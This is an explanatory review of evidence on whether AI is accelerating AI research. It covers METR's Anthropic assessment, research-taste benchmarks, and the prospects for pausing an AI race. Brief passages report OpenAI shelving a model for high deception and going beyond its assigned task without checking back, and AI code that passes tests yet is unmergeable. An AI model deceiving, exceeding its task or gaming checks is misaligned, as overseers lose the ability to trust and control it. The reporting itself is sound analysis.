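METR got a much closer look later that year, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far of AI's effect on research at a leading company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes its methods and figures. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the data covered both released and unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

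The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
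| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

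Unreleased models make the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models fit that explanation much less well. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so confirmation bias is unlikely to explain their finding.

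METR's figures cover only well-specified tasks that a program or another AI can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower. METR also thought that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, and that the best models were approaching full marks on the benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. This matches the figure from Kwa's central estimate and Greenblatt's rule, which is encouraging but not strong evidence, since both numbers depend on rough guesses.

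Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

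METR's independence therefore matters. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion when Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

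In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

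The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses twice the old pace as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, because every estimate in the table is above 1. It is weaker evidence that the pace has doubled, and weaker still as evidence of how much of the speedup is due to AI.

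### The view from outside

Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data that Epoch had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People developed that method, so acceleration is not in itself a sign of recursive self-improvement.

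Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of these models, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 beat that trend in November 2026 with a record score of 174. The public frontier shows no obvious doubling of pace like Anthropic's, but the two can differ because a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier until it catches up, and the most capable models are often unreleased. A two-year average could also hide a recent change.

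METR's time horizon, another popular measure, is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. Favaro and Clark report that the horizon of leading models has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In their examples, it rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 1.5 hours a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

However, equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the tasks a model can complete from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are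 tenfold increases. The first year in Favaro and Clark's examples includes most of the range between two and 30 minutes, so its 22-fold rise may not represent more progress than the eightfold rise in the second year.

By 2026, the best models had also exceeded the range of METR's test, which could show only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs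 useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so doubling progress on well-specified tasks does not double progress across all of AI research.

Instead of relying on benchmarks, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush counted discoveries in an August 2026 study for METR, using public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether the rate had changed. Counting discoveries comes closer to measuring research than counting lines of code does. But the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking, and a simple count gives a minor software flaw the same weight as a major one.

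Revenue is easier to measure, but it can be misleading. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, even if neither company speeds up.

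### Does the speed-up feed itself?

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a runaway process. METR had only about a year of data at the faster pace, which is too little to tell which, because the growth paths compared earlier differed little after so short a time.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must already be far larger than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

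1. AI progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and the growth of compute has not changed, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour has to increase by the square of the gain, or about four- to ninefold.
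3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's rough guess is that researchers are getting ten times as much done as they would without AI.

Some Anthropic staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain. This fits, but it is weaker support than it seems, because self-reports have been badly wrong before and a small change in the second step would change the answer a lot. For example, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 changes the range from four- to ninefold to 3.5- to 7.4-fold.

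Cotra warns that if the gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same calculation also gives a reason for caution, because if doubling the pace takes ten times the labour, most of the extra work is going into overcoming fixed computing power and harder problems. A twelvefold gain also would not clearly pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration described earlier. It would have passed if it had come with a rise of 16 points on the index, but Anthropic's newest models are more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is smaller.

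Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw. He thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the loop into three links:

- **More capable AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
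- **More labour increases total research effort.** If research depended strictly on the supply of chips, extra labour would have made little difference. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing power counts against that view, but a shortage of chips could still take effect later.
- **More research effort produces more capable AI.** Some recent progress came from research becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, so this link also looks slightly stronger.

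METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports the second link, although Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way". He expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if progress did not keep accelerating.

Anthropic's fast year also doesn't show whether AI can sustain acceleration by itself, because computing power and staff were growing too. Kwa estimated in July 2026 that computing power was tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule would alone increase research effort about 1.6-fold a year. To measure the loop's strength, researchers would need to know how much of the speed-up would remain if chip supply and staff numbers stopped growing.

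## Can AI do all of AI research, or only the parts that are easy to check?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled covers only work that is easy to grade. AI research also includes work that is much harder to grade, such as choosing a problem and deciding whether a surprising result is real. If AI improves quickly only at the work that is easy to grade, people will have to do the rest, which may limit how fast research can go.

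### Training on answers a computer can check

Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer, for example by running the model's code against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like its successful attempts. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this method with many of the past year's gains.

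AI works best when its results can be checked quickly and cheaply, with a test that is hard to cheat. A computer can time thousands of versions of a program in a day. Nobody can grade thousands of choices of research problem that quickly, because it may take years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing. Models therefore get much more practice at writing fast programs than at choosing research problems.

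Making code run faster is an ideal task for this kind of training. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to speed the code up without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so AI training as a whole did not become 52 times faster. But the models overtook people at this task within a year.

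Some parts of AI research are also easier to check than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run, which is easy to test, than with designing new kinds of network, which is expensive to test.

### When code passes the tests but fails review

The merge study mentioned in the last section shows how misleading an automatic score can be. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes. After adjusting for this strictness, the rejection rate for AI changes that passed the tests was about half. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke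 different code or did not fix the problem.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and unlike human developers, the models could not respond to reviewers' comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, so it does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. But if a company let AI improve itself using only automatic scores, part of the apparent progress might be useless code that passes tests.

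### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research that has no automatic score. The research questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's new data differ from the data it learned from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

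The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas were similar to the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, then concluded that no method of that kind could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

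The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected their drafts in every round and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model found a better source of data but failed in mostly the same ways.

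Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had done the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases probably don't explain such clear rejections, but they are a reason to be careful about the broader conclusion. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

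If agents still fail in these ways, people have to decide when to abandon a line of research, and a fully autonomous loop is not yet possible. But acceleration may not need full autonomy. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic argue that breakthroughs like the transformer are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions is 5 per cent of the work and AI makes the rest almost instantaneous, then by Amdahl's law research could still go about 20 times faster. Kirgis and colleagues agree that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

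### Can AI choose the next step?

Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude only the work up to each moment and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons in November 2025, and those from Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

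The 64 per cent figure does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose these moments knowing that the researcher had gone wrong. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, the judge would prefer the models' suggestions about 42 per cent of the time, but the real mix is unknown. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess how the models' suggestions would have, because nobody carried them out.

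The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. But it is modest given that each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The results suggest that Claude was becoming a useful adviser to researchers who had gone wrong, but not yet a good replacement for those who were doing well.

### 97 per cent against 23

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People might face this problem when supervising machines cleverer than themselves. A method scores 0 per cent if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 100 per cent if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers.

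According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers reached 23 per cent after seven days of improving existing methods, and Claude reached 97 per cent after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the work, sharing ideas on a forum and submitting results to a scoring server. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost only about $18,000. Two people working eight-hour days would have spent about 110 hours in seven days, so the agents had roughly seven times as much working time.

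Claude proposed its own hypotheses and designed every experiment, which is more than optimizing a piece of code. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the models being trained were small. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. A research loop that produced many such results would improve the next Claude much less than its own measures suggested.

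In this kind of research, agents may not need people to give them a starting idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents tried to correct faults such as flattery and deception in AI models, and did no better when they started from human-written ideas. Here too, success was measured by benchmarks chosen in advance. Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively.

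### TasteVal: better experiments from the same chips

Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at designing experiments and interpreting results. The model under test proposed experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts did the same job under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. If that attempt needed 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

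Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Claude Opus 4.8, which had failed the shadow evaluations, had a multiplier of only 0.84. Its failures may therefore be a poor guide to what newer models can do.

This result matters because a shortage of experimental compute could limit a software explosion. TasteVal defines taste so that doubling it helps a model as much as doubling the speed of its chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its probability of a singularity driven by improvements in taste alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on their small tasks.

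The trend also looks less dramatic when measured by final scores. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so the recent change is mainly that models reach good results sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that strong human researchers measured how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation.

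TasteVal found no new inventions in the 540 AI submissions it classified, or in any of the human submissions. The tasks probably did not require invention, so the results can't show whether AI is capable of it.

In most of the experiments, the model could see a score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and no human experts tried the harder version. Even then, the models were given a problem to work on, so TasteVal does not test whether they can choose one.

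### Choosing the question

Evidence about choosing problems is less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, while other researchers did so about 77 per cent of the time. Most models did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

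Political science shows a similar pattern. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Design may not always be easier than choosing questions, in AI or in other fields. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that people later published. The proposals matched the broad directions people took but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

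*TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* both measure agreement with human researchers, so an AI with better judgement than ours could also score badly. But there is no sign yet that this explains the low scores. Even if AI becomes excellent at running experiments, progress could slow if it keeps using them to study unimportant questions. This is a growing problem at Anthropic, where staff working with Claude now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue.

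### What the Riemann proof adds

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

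The proof shows that AI can do more than shallow work on checkable problems, since mathematicians had tried to solve this one for more than 160 years. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Everyone already knew that the question was important, and Lean could check whether each part of the argument was correct. A researcher deciding whether to abandon a disappointing experiment doesn't know in advance that the question is important, and has no similar tool to check whether the decision is right.

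The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can far exceed people in some kinds of difficult thinking, but much weaker evidence that it will do so in all of them. It makes a singularity in mathematics and algorithm design more plausible. A broader singularity would also require AI to do well at tasks where nobody can define success in advance.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in AI research depends only on narrow capabilities. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while medicine, management and manufacturing changed at an ordinary pace.

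Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each algorithmic gain reaches them. In their model, algorithmic progress accelerates when the total strength of its feedback, E, is above 1. Let s be the percentage change in this pass-through for each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

E + s > 1.

If E is 1.2 and s is −0.3, algorithms accelerate, but progress in broad capabilities slows down because E + s is only 0.9. The table shows what happens if both values stay constant and every speed and share starts at 1.

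| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | Share of each gain passed on | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.98 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

These values are invented, and nobody has measured s for broad capabilities. It might be negative if those capabilities need data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues also think progress on easily checked tasks could eventually spill over into other work, which would make s less negative or even positive.

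If AI sped up only work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, it would still affect the economy, because that work is valuable. But this would not be a singularity in the broad sense unless it led to machines that could also learn to do work that is harder to check.

### A "Goodhart singularity"?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI improving itself in an isolated data centre would optimize its test scores and only appear to approach superintelligence.

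Reed argues that getting good at most things requires practice. AI can learn programming from billions of lines of code, which are the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently would not help if the relevant data did not exist.

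Reed argues that simulation would not solve the problem either, because an AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of that job is realistic. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company can't fully know what customers will buy until it offers them something. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but through slow and expensive use in the real world.

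Salvaggio has a different worry, that AI researchers will lack variety. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio expects self-improvement without new outside information to resemble a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, with each pass adding more noise. The shadow evaluations fit this picture, since the agents kept refining failed approaches. The supervision experiment fits less well, because nine copies of one model made rapid progress together. However, they could check their work against a reliable score, and Salvaggio's concern is strongest where no such score exists.

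The main reply is that AI will invent a better way of learning, which is also Davidson's answer to the shortage of data. A later system could then learn other jobs quickly, without first mastering them inside the data centre. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic add that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models fail at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

Reed answers that nobody could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. This objection is weaker than the one about missing data, because researchers can set aside hundreds of unfamiliar games, programs and scientific problems and measure how quickly a system learns each one. Such tests would miss much of real life, but a method that did well on all of them would probably be useful elsewhere too.

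Some evidence also suggests that models can work without a ready-made score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real scores poorly, while Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. Working without a given score is a small version of what Reed says will be difficult, and the models' lower multipliers suggest that he is partly right.

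The reply still depends on a general learning method that nobody has demonstrated. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a member of the team said it was unclear how much training on one hard-to-check research task would improve performance on others, and thought that models would already be much stronger if this were easy. Even with such a method, an AI would need time to learn from customers, patients and factories. Reed's argument therefore suggests that a broad singularity would take longer than a narrow one. It is weaker evidence that a broad singularity would never happen, especially since AI companies already learn from the people who use their models.

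## Could people stop or slow it?

Even if AI became able to do all of AI research, companies or governments could refuse to let it. Chalmers would call that refusal a defeater. Vinge thought the advantages of automation would make any ban fail. His argument is about how people behave, so evidence about chips and algorithms can't settle it.

### The competition argument

The current version of Vinge's argument concerns a race between AI companies, and between the United States and China. It has three premises:

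1. The leader gains a great deal, and anyone who stops gives that up to a rival.
2. A company or country could break an agreement to stop without others noticing.
3. No authority can force everyone to keep such an agreement.

If all three are true, everyone may keep going even though everyone would prefer a world in which they all stopped.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic used to promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, but it dropped the promise in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Kaplan explained that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors continued.

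The argument also assumes that winning is good for the winner. Katja Grace of AI Impacts questioned this in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. If the technology might kill everyone, including its builders, being first is not obviously in anyone's interest.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two rivals each value winning at +10, losing at −10, and a catastrophe at −90. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if both stop, each gets 0. The table gives one rival's average result.

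| Risk of catastrophe if one races / both race | Race while the other stops | Stop while the other races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | +5 | −14 | −9 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 15% / 20% | −5 | −22 | −18 | Do what the other does |
| 20% / 40% | −10 | −26 | −36 | Stop, whatever the other does |

When the risk is low, both rivals race and end up at −9, though both would be better off at 0. This is the situation in the competition argument. At risks of 15 and 20 per cent, racing is no longer the only sensible choice. Each rival should stop if it thinks there is more than a 44 per cent chance that the other will stop too, so a reliable way to check on the other could be enough to end the race. Similarly, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic expect their company would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

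The numbers do not account for the possibility that rivals may disagree about the risk. A company that puts the risk at 5 per cent will race against one that puts it at 20 per cent.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Simultaneous inventions are some evidence for it. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Stopping one inventor therefore rarely stops an invention, but a whole society might still be able to stop one.

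Critics reply that people choose which technologies to fund, buy and permit. In a 1984 study of the bicycle, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that several designs competed and that different groups of riders wanted different things from them. The winning design looks inevitable only after most people have forgotten the others.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a more defensible version of determinism, in which groups that refuse a useful technology may lose wealth or wars to groups that adopt it, so it can spread even if few people want it to. This is Vinge's argument in general form. It holds only where competition is strong and rivals can't agree to limit it, so whether a technology can be stopped is a factual question about the competition.

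Companies also create some of that competition themselves. Anthropic says it wants to lead so that others will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's effort to lead also pushes others to race. When a company goes ahead on the grounds that its rivals would do so anyway, those rivals can point to it and use the same excuse.

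Grace's essay lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed or abandoned, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. In one of her medical examples, US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year. Not all of this restraint was wise, but it shows that people can slow or stop even valuable technologies. Since Grace was collecting examples of restraint, her list can't show how often attempts at restraint fail.

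### Three cases of restraint

In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied until February 1975, when attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. The pause probably did little harm, and it gave researchers time to write the rules.

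Many countries forbid scientists to edit the genes of embryos that will become children, even though the method is fairly cheap and a country that used it successfully might gain an advantage. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited such embryos, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Hardly anyone is known to have done so since.

The third case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch missile factories. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

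| Technology | Cost of taking part | Can outsiders see a violation? | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining DNA, 1974–75 | Low | Rarely | Uncertain at the time |
| Editing human embryos | Low | Usually only after a birth | Low |
| Medium-range missiles | High | Usually, with inspectors | High |
| Frontier AI | High, but falling for any given ability | They can see data centres, but not what the chips are doing | High |

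AI is like the missiles in its cost and military value, but violations of an agreement to limit it would be harder to detect. Biological weapons are a worrying precedent for that combination. A 1972 convention banned them without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

The missile treaty is also limited as a precedent, because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and gave up only a small part of their power. Stopping frontier AI would mean giving up much more. The cases refute the claim that nobody ever holds back a useful or military technology, but none involved a technology with AI's combination of commercial value, military value and secrecy.

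### What a verifiable pause would require

For a pause to be meaningful, according to Favaro and Clark, several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. They warn that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified difficult agreements before, including the INF Treaty, but building the necessary systems and trust took decades.

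Two proposals would make cheating easier to detect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, much as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has adopted this measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent and uses more for customers and safety research. An auditor who knew how many chips the company had could notice a large amount of unexplained computing, but would miss an undeclared data centre.

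Better algorithms make enforcement harder over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years. If an agreement limited only the size of training runs, the limit would have to keep falling, and more and more organisations would have enough computing power to break it. A lasting agreement would therefore probably have to restrict research on algorithms as well, which is even harder to observe.

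Competition with China is the most common reason given for not slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it alone paused for longer than that. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The United States would then lose less of its lead during a pause, though this effect would weaken as Chinese companies caught up and had less to gain from copying.

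According to Amodei, the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help build trust, but it wouldn't limit what either country can develop.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, shortly before its planned debut. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. The Wall Street Journal called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. However, OpenAI kept developing the technology. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

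In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it has also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

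On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). He called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down.

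Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

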